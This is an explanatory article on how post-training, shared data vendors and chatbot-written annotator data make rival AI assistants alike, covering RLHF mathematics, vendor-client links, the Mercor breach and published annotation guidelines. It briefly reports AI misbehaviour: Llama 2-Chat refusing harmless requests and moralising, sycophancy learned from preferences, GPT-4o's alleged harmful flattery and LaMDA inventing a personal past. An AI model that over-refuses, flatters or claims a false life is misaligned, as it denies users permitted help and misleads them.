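# Shared data vendors, chatbot-written training data and the similarity of AI assistants

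## How paid human writing shapes a chatbot's manner

A large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained to predict text, which it can then use to write answers. The first and largest part of its training, pretraining, uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. A later part, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and keeps to a recognisable tone. People produce much of the material for post-training. AI developers pay companies called data vendors, which recruit and manage workers to write sample answers and judge the answers of models. People who do this work are called annotators, and those who work through a vendor are called contractors.

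A few data vendors have served several rival developers at once, and some workers paid to write training data have used ChatGPT or a similar program to write it. Both facts are relevant to the common observation that competing companies' assistants have much the same persona (their tone, traits, habits of phrasing and descriptions of themselves).

### Imitation

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how a bare text predictor and a finished assistant respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued the text with George W. Bush's name, then the governor of Florida, some dated news items and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, answered with a full sentence naming Bush, added the dates of his two terms and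 stopped.

The first step from one to the other is imitation. Annotators receive prompts and write the answers that a good assistant would give, and a collection of such answers is called demonstration data. Developers train the model on it with the same loss (the number that training pushes down) as in pretraining:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the annotator's answer. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the annotator's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Training reduces the loss, so it makes the annotator's continuation more likely at every position. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum because they want the model to write answers rather than questions.

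The formula is the same for content and manner. A cheerful opening, the dash that starts a bullet point, the words "it may be worth" and the name of a president are all made up of tokens, and each token enters the sum in the same way.

### Preference

Composing a good answer is slow work, and Lambert notes that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one. Annotators therefore also compare answers that models have written. Their choices make up preference data, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to give each answer a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

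P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that an annotator will choose A. Equal scores give 50%. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

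In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the version trained by imitation. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Lambert's textbook illustrates how this turns an annotator's taste into a habit with two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The answer in the style of an early language model is one sentence long and recommends a regular bedtime, no caffeine in the evening and a dark, quiet room. The modern answer has a title, a stated goal with a small joke in it, a numbered list for tonight and a bulleted list for every day. It ends by saying that lasting or severe trouble "can be worth" discussing with a clinician. The two answers give much of the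 same advice but differ most in tone, length, hedging and formatting.

If an annotator writes the second answer as a demonstration, the model becomes more likely to open its next piece of advice with a title. If annotators instead only compare the two answers, and choose the long one in 73 of 100 such pairs, the reward model fits the data best when it scores the long answer one point higher. The data record which answer the annotators chose, but not why. Perhaps they liked the tip about morning light and didn't care about the bullets. But if the chosen answers contain bullets often enough, the reward model gives bullets higher scores, and the assistant then uses them even when answering questions about contract law or a death in the family.

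The last step can also exaggerate a preference, because it trains the assistant to get high scores rather than to match how often annotators chose each option. With the standard penalty, of strength β, ideal training multiplies the assistant's original odds of writing A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If the scores differ by 1 and β is 0.2, the odds are multiplied by about 148. The assistant can end up doing something nearly every time even though annotators chose against it roughly a quarter of the time.

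Lambert lists wordiness, formatting habits and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth) among the biases that pass easily from preference data into finished models. The first two are easier to detect and correct. Sycophancy reflects a weakness in the annotators who judge the answers, and a developer may not think to mention it in the written guidelines that tell them what a good answer is.

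### InstructGPT

The historical template for this practice is InstructGPT, a set of assistants that OpenAI made from its text predictor GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor. According to the paper's appendices, candidates took a screening test that measured how closely they agreed with the researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers also asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge.

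Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures.

The amounts of training data were small by the standards of language models:

| Training set | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from OpenAI's customers | What contractors added |
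|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model gave the scores |

The written answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Including the answers that OpenAI kept aside for validation, the demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, or roughly 470,000 English words, which is less than *War and Peace*. The amount of distinct writing is smaller still, because the researchers used some of the same instructions in several training examples. Each ranking gave several comparisons, since four ranked answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Some 33,000 prompts therefore gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the researchers dropped ties. Because of the cost, OpenAI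 got only one contractor's opinion on most of these.

This small amount of work had a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Post-training the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

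InstructGPT also sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. When the researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own guidelines were partly to blame. They had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", so the contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a phrase in the guidelines helped make the model hedge.

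InstructGPT's makers said that it acquired the preferences of both the contractors, who wrote and ranked responses, and the makers themselves, who wrote the guidelines and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Two of their checks suggest that it mattered little which individual contractors did the work. A separate group from the same vendors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. The researchers also divided the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.

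That is equally consistent with workers from the same vendors sharing a taste, with all of them following OpenAI's guidelines, and with most people liking the same answers. Separating these explanations would require studying the same workers under different guidelines, or different workers under the same ones. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how guidelines affect the data and the model.

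### Post-training in 2026

Developers have since added to the InstructGPT recipe. Experts now write scoring criteria, known as rubrics, for individual tasks. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), about 900 training tasks had 10 to 40 criteria each, and an answer's reward was the share of criteria it met. Feedback from AI models has replaced some of the human judging, and automatic checks can supply the reward for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

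Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Lambert adds that, apart from preference data, developers now want paid human work mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Thousands of hand-written answers therefore explain the manner of assistants from 2022 and 2023 better than that of assistants from 2026.

Manner can still count for a lot under a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria, so whoever writes the criteria and sets the weights also decides how much a pleasant tone counts. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), with 402 prompts and about seven criteria for each, training improved style, phrasing and format the most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

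### Model text with and without permission

Models write some of the text in post-training data by design. OpenAI's contractors, for example, ranked answers written by versions of InstructGPT. Lambert reports that comparisons still work best when the answers come from the family of models being trained.

Annotators may also correct a model's draft. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend's work for Scale AI's platform Outlier. The friend, a mathematics and philosophy student, set a mathematics problem and supplied the final answer, and a model tried to reason its way to it. He marked the first wrong line and wrote the correct step, and the model continued from that point. It typically needed up to three or four corrections before the reasoning was correct throughout. The model may well write most of such a transcript, but the client has ordered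 it that way and knows which lines the model wrote.

An annotator who has agreed to write an answer may, without permission, ask ChatGPT for one and submit it as their own. An annotator can also let a chatbot choose between two answers, so that the data records the chatbot's choice but contains none of its sentences. Either way, the developer has paid for human work and believes it has received it. The imitation loss works the same way on a pasted answer as on a genuine one, so the developer's model learns to continue text as ChatGPT would. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers often do it deliberately, but here it happens without the developer's knowledge, and the model being distilled may be a competitor's.

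### Two claims about likeness

Shared vendors could make rival assistants alike, because people who write and rank answers for several developers may bring the same tastes and working habits to each product. The main objection is that the buyer also helps decide what the workers produce. Lambert describes contracts in which buyer and vendor agree on detailed guidelines before the work begins, so two developers could ask the same person for opposite things. The answers that annotators compare also usually come from the buyer's own models.

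The other claim is that chatbot-written data makes AI assistants alike, because answers pasted from one popular chatbot spread its manner into the training of its competitors. This may not take many answers. Lambert rejects the idea that post-training is only a matter of style, but accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. Those examples would be used on their own, though, and pasted answers have a weaker effect when they are scattered among many genuine ones.

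Both claims could be true, but neither depends on the other. A shared workforce could make assistants similar even if the workers wrote every word themselves. Workers who all pasted in answers from the same chatbot could also make assistants similar, even if no two developers shared a vendor.

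## Which data companies worked for which AI developers

Shared vendors can help explain why assistants are alike only if rival developers hired the same companies. They did, but the evidence is uneven. Developers and vendors seldom name each other, though OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT names Scale AI. Most of the other evidence comes from journalists who spoke to workers and insiders or obtained internal documents.

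### Scale, Surge and Mercor

Scale AI was for years the best-known data vendor. It recruited workers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the Berlin research organisation AlgorithmWatch, lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that have bought from Scale. Outlier doesn't reveal its clients, but AlgorithmWatch cites documents that point to Google and Meta. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* (June 2025) describes Google and OpenAI as major Scale customers. Scale claims on its home page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, that it powers 90% of the world's leading generative-AI developers. Meta is the only maker of a major chatbot among the clients on that page.

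Surge AI is less famous than Scale but probably larger. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, founded it in 2020 and built it without outside investors. SiliconANGLE's *Data labeling startup Surge AI reportedly seeking $1B in first capital raise* (2025) put its 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion, against $870 million for Scale, and named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as customers. Surge's worker site is Data Annotation Tech. According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, the site recruited more narrowly than Remotasks, checked work more tightly and paid better, at around $30 an hour. Because vendors use several names, the same company can be counted more than once. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, for instance, lists Surge and DataAnnotation as two brokers of expert labour.

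Mercor, the youngest of the three, started in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI to interview engineers. It changed course when AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its clients. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, adds two newer developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind assistants.

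Some developers have also used several vendors at once. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, relays Business Insider's interviews with four people whom Meta hired through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr to review conversations with its chatbots. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, cites a TechCrunch report that Meta also turned to Surge and Mercor. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies several Chinese clients of the vendors.

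The table gives dates when, according to a source, the two companies were working together, because the start and end dates of most contracts are not public.

| Vendor | Developer | Period | Kind of work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | OpenAI | By 2022, until 2025 | Sample answers and rankings for InstructGPT; later work unspecified | OpenAI's own paper; press reporting on its departure (SiliconANGLE) |
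| Scale AI, including Outlier | Google | Until 2025 | Unspecified | Press reporting (Newcomer); documents that AlgorithmWatch cites |
| Scale AI, including Outlier | Meta | 2025 onwards | Review of chatbot conversations | Press interviews with workers (Smith); Scale AI's home page |
| Scale AI | Anthropic, Microsoft | Undated | Unspecified | Press reporting (AlgorithmWatch) |
| Alignerr | Meta | 2025 | Review of chatbot conversations | Press interviews with workers (Smith) |
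| Surge AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 2025 | Data labelling | Press reporting (SiliconANGLE) |
| Surge AI | Meta | 2025 | Training data | Press reporting, second-hand (Casilli) |
| Surge AI | Tencent, Z.ai, Moonshot AI | 2026 | Simulated tasks for reinforcement learning | Press reporting (ChinaTalk) |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | By 2026 | Expert-written data and assessment of answers | Press reporting (The Next Web, 茄子) |
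| Mercor | Meta | 2025 to spring 2026 | Training data | Press reporting (The Next Web, Casilli) |
| Mercor | Alibaba | 2026 | Simulated programming tasks | Sales data that ChinaTalk obtained |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are each listed with all three large vendors, though not always in the same years. Only one row is based on a developer's own paper.

A client list shows who bought from whom, but not how much. Suppose that developer A gets a share aᵥ of its paid human data from vendor v, and developer B gets a share bᵥ. If someone picks one item at random from each developer's data, the chance that both came from the same vendor is

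S = Σᵥ aᵥbᵥ

If both developers buy 80% of their data from Scale and 20% from Surge, S is 0.68. If B instead buys 10% from Scale and 90% from Surge, S falls to 0.26, although the client lists are the same. Developers don't publish these shares, so outsiders can't calculate S for any real pair.

### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, The Information reported. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" group. One person familiar with the terms told Newcomer that Meta would give Wang the votes attached to its shares, which would leave Meta without control of Scale on paper.

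Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. By July, according to SiliconANGLE, Google and OpenAI had both gone to Surge because they still feared that the work they ordered from Scale would reveal their research and priorities to Meta. Scale replied that its customer base remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customers' data.

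According to a TechCrunch report that Casilli cites, Meta then found Scale's data poorer than promised and shifted work to the same alternatives, Mercor and Surge. Casilli is a severe critic who compares the whole deal to a Ponzi scheme, but the account of the shift comes from TechCrunch. If the report is correct, Google and OpenAI left Scale to get away from Meta but were sharing another vendor with Meta within months.

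Scale has not recovered its former place. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that several longtime customers stopped buying after the Meta deal, and that contracts with large enterprises and government agencies have helped to raise revenue. Forbes expects Scale's revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, whereas Scale had expected about $2 billion for 2025. When Scale AI (2026) announced a new chief executive in July 2026, it still said that its data supported model development at "many of the major frontier labs", without naming any. It also laid off dozens of people that year from the team that serves those labs.

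### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, Mercor was among the companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. A hacking group called TeamPCP stole the credentials of someone who maintained the library. The group used them on 27 March to publish two malicious versions, according to The Next Web. These were online for only about 40 minutes, but they collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them.

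According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the attackers took about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These items add up to the whole amount and don't specifically include client datasets or guidelines, though some may still have been taken. Livemint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* describes samples posted by a second group, Lapsus$, that included material from Slack, the workplace messaging service. Mercor runs some of its projects in Slack channels. Its spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' data.

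The fear was that the attackers had stolen several developers' rules for selecting and labelling data at once. Meta suspended all work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI opened an inquiry but kept its projects running, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. The Next Web's summary says Anthropic was investigating, but the article itself reports only that Anthropic had made no public comment. In *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026), a Meta spokesman confirmed the suspension and Anthropic declined to comment.

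By then contractors had filed at least seven class actions. Plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and passed the results to clients, and that it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Even if the claim about training material is true, the "other companies" might be the contractors' former employers rather than rival AI developers, so it is weak evidence that any developer received a competitor's data.

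Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in late July, according to 茄子. Mercor kept growing without Meta. In June its monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. In October, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, cited Mercor's own figure of around 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week.

### Did the work spread out?

There are more large vendors in 2026 than there were when Scale and Surge dominated the business. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* puts annual revenue at $1.1 billion for Handshake, a careers network for students that now also supplies training data. It attributes part of Handshake's growth to customers who left Scale and part to Meta pausing its work with Mercor. Micro1, another broker of expert labour, went from $100 million to $500 million in annualised revenue within eight months, according to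 Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. These figures are gross revenue, most of which can go to the workers. Mercor, for example, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

But the vendors that gained from the two upheavals also serve competing developers. Surge took on the customers who left Scale, and Mercor's client list is as broad as Scale's ever was. Suppose that two developers once bought everything from Scale and now divide their spending evenly among the same three vendors. S would fall from 1 to one-third, which is a large drop but still leaves considerable overlap. The true figures could be higher or lower, and a vendor's name is only a rough guide to who did the work, because a person can register with more than one platform. A developer that moves a project from Outlier to Mercor may get some of the same workers.

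### The workers behind the client lists

The table shows only that developers used the same companies. Two developers that share a vendor may also draw on the same pool of workers, employ the same individuals, issue the same guidelines or buy the same data, or they may share nothing else. These possibilities would have very different effects on an assistant's manner.

The pools of workers that AI developers draw on probably overlap. Outlier and Mercor recruit for many clients at once, and Surge advertises the overlap on its website, where ChinaTalk found it offering reinforcement learning environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". But a client can choose a small group from a vendor's pool, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Two developers could both use Mercor, with one hiring lawyers and the other hiring programmers. The vendors don't publish how they assign people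 to projects.

There is limited direct evidence that some individuals have worked for more than one developer. The four contractors in Smith's article had worked on Meta's projects and on similar ones for other Silicon Valley clients, and they said that unredacted personal details turned up more often in Meta's. The article doesn't name the other clients, and four people are too few to show how common it is to work for more than one developer.

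Workers often don't know which AI developer they are working for, because nobody tells them who the client is. 凤凰网 follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her job in content marketing to AI and then joined Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing the ideal answer to each, and listing the criteria that made it ideal. The managers referred only to "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she began and later cancelled it. On her next project, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, checking how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Both jobs bear directly on an assistant's manner, but Katya had no way of knowing whether she had done them for the same developer or for two competitors.

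### The trade in worker accounts

Sometimes even the vendor doesn't know who did the work. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada or Spain earns far more than one registered in Kenya or India. Workers in poorer countries therefore buy or rent accounts from people in richer ones. AlgorithmWatch found this trade in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, where people offered accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

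Its reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members and posed as a man living in Spain. A member with a Kenyan phone number began to open an Outlier account using the invented man's phone number. The member connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a private home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photograph of an identity document. The member told them that he got ten false accounts a day ready for work.

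The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid $70, then another $30 for a supposed "fraud extension", and gave up when the seller demanded $50 more. They never received the account.

In a further test, they pretended to own an account and offered 40% of its earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six people, all from Kenya, where Remotasks had operated on a large scale until it closed there in March 2024. One showed a Canadian account that he had used the week before and said its owner gave him half the pay. Another had screenshots of an Italian account, with dates, project names and the proxy's address. A third claimed to run a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why.

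Sellers in such groups have reason to exaggerate, and at least one was a scammer. The reporters never completed a paid task on a borrowed account, and their tests can't show what share of Outlier's work is done through such accounts. But the workers' screenshots make it likely that some is. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works for the platform said it had begun banning many more people.

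The trade in accounts makes workers harder to count, because one person may work through several accounts and a whole team may work through one. Records of where annotators live may also be wrong, so a developer that pays for Canadian English may get answers written in Nairobi. Banning an account achieves less if its user can rent another, including when a vendor removes a contractor for using AI.

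### Bespoke and ready-made data

Two developers would be most strongly linked if they trained on the same examples, but this is unlikely for most human data. A developer usually orders data for its own models and under its own instructions, and the contract keeps the work confidential. Google and OpenAI left Scale to protect that confidentiality.

Since then, however, a market has grown for ready-made "off-the-shelf" datasets, which vendors can sell to several buyers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of an investigation by Forbes, names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the American companies that serve both American and Chinese developers. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel AI charges for finished data products rather than for hours of labour. Selling the same data a second time costs the vendor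 almost nothing, and Inc. Russia puts Micro1's gross margin on such products at 80 to 90%.

ChinaTalk goes further and says that Chinese developers have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, because those companies' purchases suggest that the products work. An American developer may pay four or five times as much to keep a product exclusive. ChinaTalk and Forbes both put Chinese spending with American vendors at around $500 million a year, but that figure is uncertain. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

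Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale, attacked Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive rejected the charge that it was helping those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and to seek more business from Chinese developers.

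Shared data therefore exists, but the known cases mostly concern skills. The typical product is a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practises a task and receives a score. ChinaTalk's example is a copy of PowerPoint with a rubric, perhaps written by consultants and designers, for judging a model's slides. Two developers who bought it would train their models towards the same idea of a good presentation. That might make the models' slides look alike, but it would do much less to explain why two assistants comfort a grieving user in the same tone.

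Common guidelines could explain that better, since they can cover tone directly, but the evidence for them is weaker still. Each contract normally has its own guidelines, and the alarm over the Mercor breach suggests that developers regard theirs as trade secrets. Leaked files on Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, show only what one developer wanted. Vendors can still pass habits between clients without sharing documents. ChinaTalk points out that a vendor that has sold one client an exclusive environment can avoid repeating its mistakes when it builds a similar one for a competitor. A project manager who has helped several developers define a good answer might also carry over some of that experience, although the evidence for this is only by analogy.

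## What annotators were told to write and reward

Developers treat their annotation guidelines as trade secrets, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published parts of theirs with their early assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reproduces the instructions for the model's final evaluation. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) includes its basic instructions and a later message to its regular workers. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) summarises the rules behind Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of Llama 2.

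The rest of the evidence comes from leaks. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes Google's 2023 rules for people who reviewed Bard's answers. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes documents that Scale AI kept for three clients. The newest rules come from Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. Cox (2026) revealed the project in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media in September.

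| Assistant | Where the workers came from | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Upwork and Scale AI | Wrote answers and ranked several model answers |
| Anthropic's early assistant (2022) | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn |
| Llama 2-Chat (Meta, 2023) | Outside vendors | Wrote prompts and answers, and chose between two replies |
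| Bard (Google, 2023) | Appen, Accenture and Scale AI | Reviewed and improved answers |
| ChatGPT, Project Lily (OpenAI, 2026) | Mercor, through the recruiter Crossing Hurdles | Summarised what the user wanted, then rated several replies from 1 to 7 |

The details about Bard's other vendors come from Fortune (2023). The details about Project Lily come from The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* and IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

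### Helpfulness, truth and harm

The early instructions use nearly the same three words. OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Anthropic asked workers to reward replies that were helpful and honest, and collected separate data on harm. Meta wanted answers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. OpenAI took its wording from a paper that Anthropic researchers had published in 2021, so the two companies' lists were not independent.

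The companies ranked these goals differently, though. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but in the final evaluation truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Evaluators could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medicine or a loan. Meta told annotators to put harmlessness above helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

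Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and one answer explains how while the other declines. An annotator following OpenAI's order of priorities for training data would tend to choose the explanation, but the same person working for Meta would choose the refusal if they thought the explanation would enable crime.

Anthropic's workers judged helpfulness and harm in separate tasks. In one, they asked the assistant for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to make it misbehave and picked the more harmful reply, which gave Anthropic examples of what to train against. The researchers later thought this setup had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because conversations in the second task became more harmful as they went on.

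Every developer wanted accurate replies, but annotators could do little to ensure them. Google let Bard's reviewers rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and told them they needn't check facts rigorously. Some had as little as three minutes, and one training example was about the dosage of a medicine. Anthropic urged its workers to be suspicious of statistics and web links, but found that they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Contractors on Project Lily flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, according to the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

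Annotators can see at a glance whether an answer is polite and well organised. If they don't have time to check the facts, they will judge more comparisons on those qualities, even when their guidelines put truth first.

### Tone

The developers' instructions were most alike on courtesy. Anthropic wanted its assistant to be polite and friendly at all times. OpenAI asked for kindness and respect, and told evaluators to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a "customer assistant". Evaluators who imagine good customer service will probably reward patience and an even temper, whether or not a rule mentions them.

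Meta controlled the prose more directly. Its reviewers approved only answers free of spelling and grammatical errors, and they could edit an answer's structure, cohesiveness and style before approving it. One team's idea of good writing could therefore affect answers written by many annotators.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's instructions discouraged chatter. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat. Anthropic told workers that a reply calling the pets cute and asking for more detail was friendly but indirect, because the assistant didn't need the detail to start helping. OpenAI counted avoiding long or rambling answers as part of being helpful.

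Finished assistants were still often wordy, perhaps because annotators who had read a rule against rambling nevertheless rewarded long answers for looking thorough. Guidelines are therefore an imperfect record of what a model learns, and two developers with similar rules may get different assistants.

Project Lily's rules mostly list faults to remove. Contractors mark down flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak", and reward more restrained, professional language. OpenAI has its own reasons to want less flattery, as several lawsuits allege that the excessive flattery of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. The early extracts contain no instructions to use flattery or emojis, so these habits probably came from elsewhere, such as the tastes of annotators and users or the pretraining text.

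### Refusals

The companies differed most over how an assistant should refuse requests. OpenAI was still exploring refusals when it published its paper on InstructGPT. Its researchers worried that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests, and they thought customers should probably be able to adjust what it refused. On the form for rating answers, contractors could mark violent content and harmful advice, but they could also mark answers that expressed moral judgment.

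Anthropic told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, but gave no standard wording in its instructions. Workers mostly chose between replies rather than writing them, so the phrasing came mainly from the model. Late in data collection, Anthropic let workers from Upwork edit replies, but this affected less than 10% of the data from the last stage. Asked in a test how to poison a girlfriend, the trained assistant apologised, called itself "just an automated assistant" and declined in a single sentence.

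Meta was much more specific. A safe answer had to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks to the user, and finally add further information if possible. One demonstration in *Llama 2* suggests how this worked in practice. An annotator wrote a prompt in which the user asked to be roasted brutally, with swearing, and then wrote the ideal reply. It apologised, said that hurting someone's feelings on purpose was never acceptable, and suggested constructive feedback instead. A contractor at OpenAI could have marked this reply as expressing moral judgment.

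Annotators were only partly responsible for such lectures. After a few thousand safety demonstrations, the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than an average annotator's. Meta then stopped collecting these demonstrations and had people compare the model's answers instead. It also used context distillation, which involves adding an instruction to a prompt, collecting the model's answer and training the model to give that answer without the instruction.

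Some of these added instructions contained templates for particular risks. The one for misinformation required the model to refute the false claim, add evidence and encourage the user to look further. Meta could apply it to any number of prompts about conspiracy theories, and the answers would all follow the same plan even though no annotator had written them.

More safety data also made Llama 2-Chat refuse more harmless requests, although it did so on only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta designed to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

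### What an assistant may claim about itself

Anthropic's instructions include another reply to the question about the dog and the cat, in which the assistant describes its family's pets and passes on advice from its son Cody, supposedly the expert on animals. Anthropic called the reply misleading and dishonest, and said the assistant could show empathy and understanding but shouldn't claim to have an independent life. The later message to regular workers suggested that they ask the model whether it had a family and encourage it to admit that it was an AI.

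Not every chatbot of the time followed this approach. Anthropic's paper compares its assistant with LaMDA, a conversational model from Google, on the question "Have you ever bullied anyone?" LaMDA answered with a story about insulting a girl's hair in first grade. Anthropic's assistant replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no independent volition.

Project Lily makes a similar distinction in 2026. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", because it can do that, but it may not offer an opinion "as a chef" or tell users that it knows what their experience is like. Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2026 thus paid people to reward much the same self-description. The rules differ slightly on warmth, because Anthropic allowed empathy and Project Lily rules out a common way of expressing it, "I know what that's like".

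Meta's summary of its rules for annotators includes no such instruction, but Llama 2-Chat called itself "just an AI" in a sample answer where it refused to argue that the moon landing was fake. A phrase can therefore become common among assistants without appearing in every developer's instructions.

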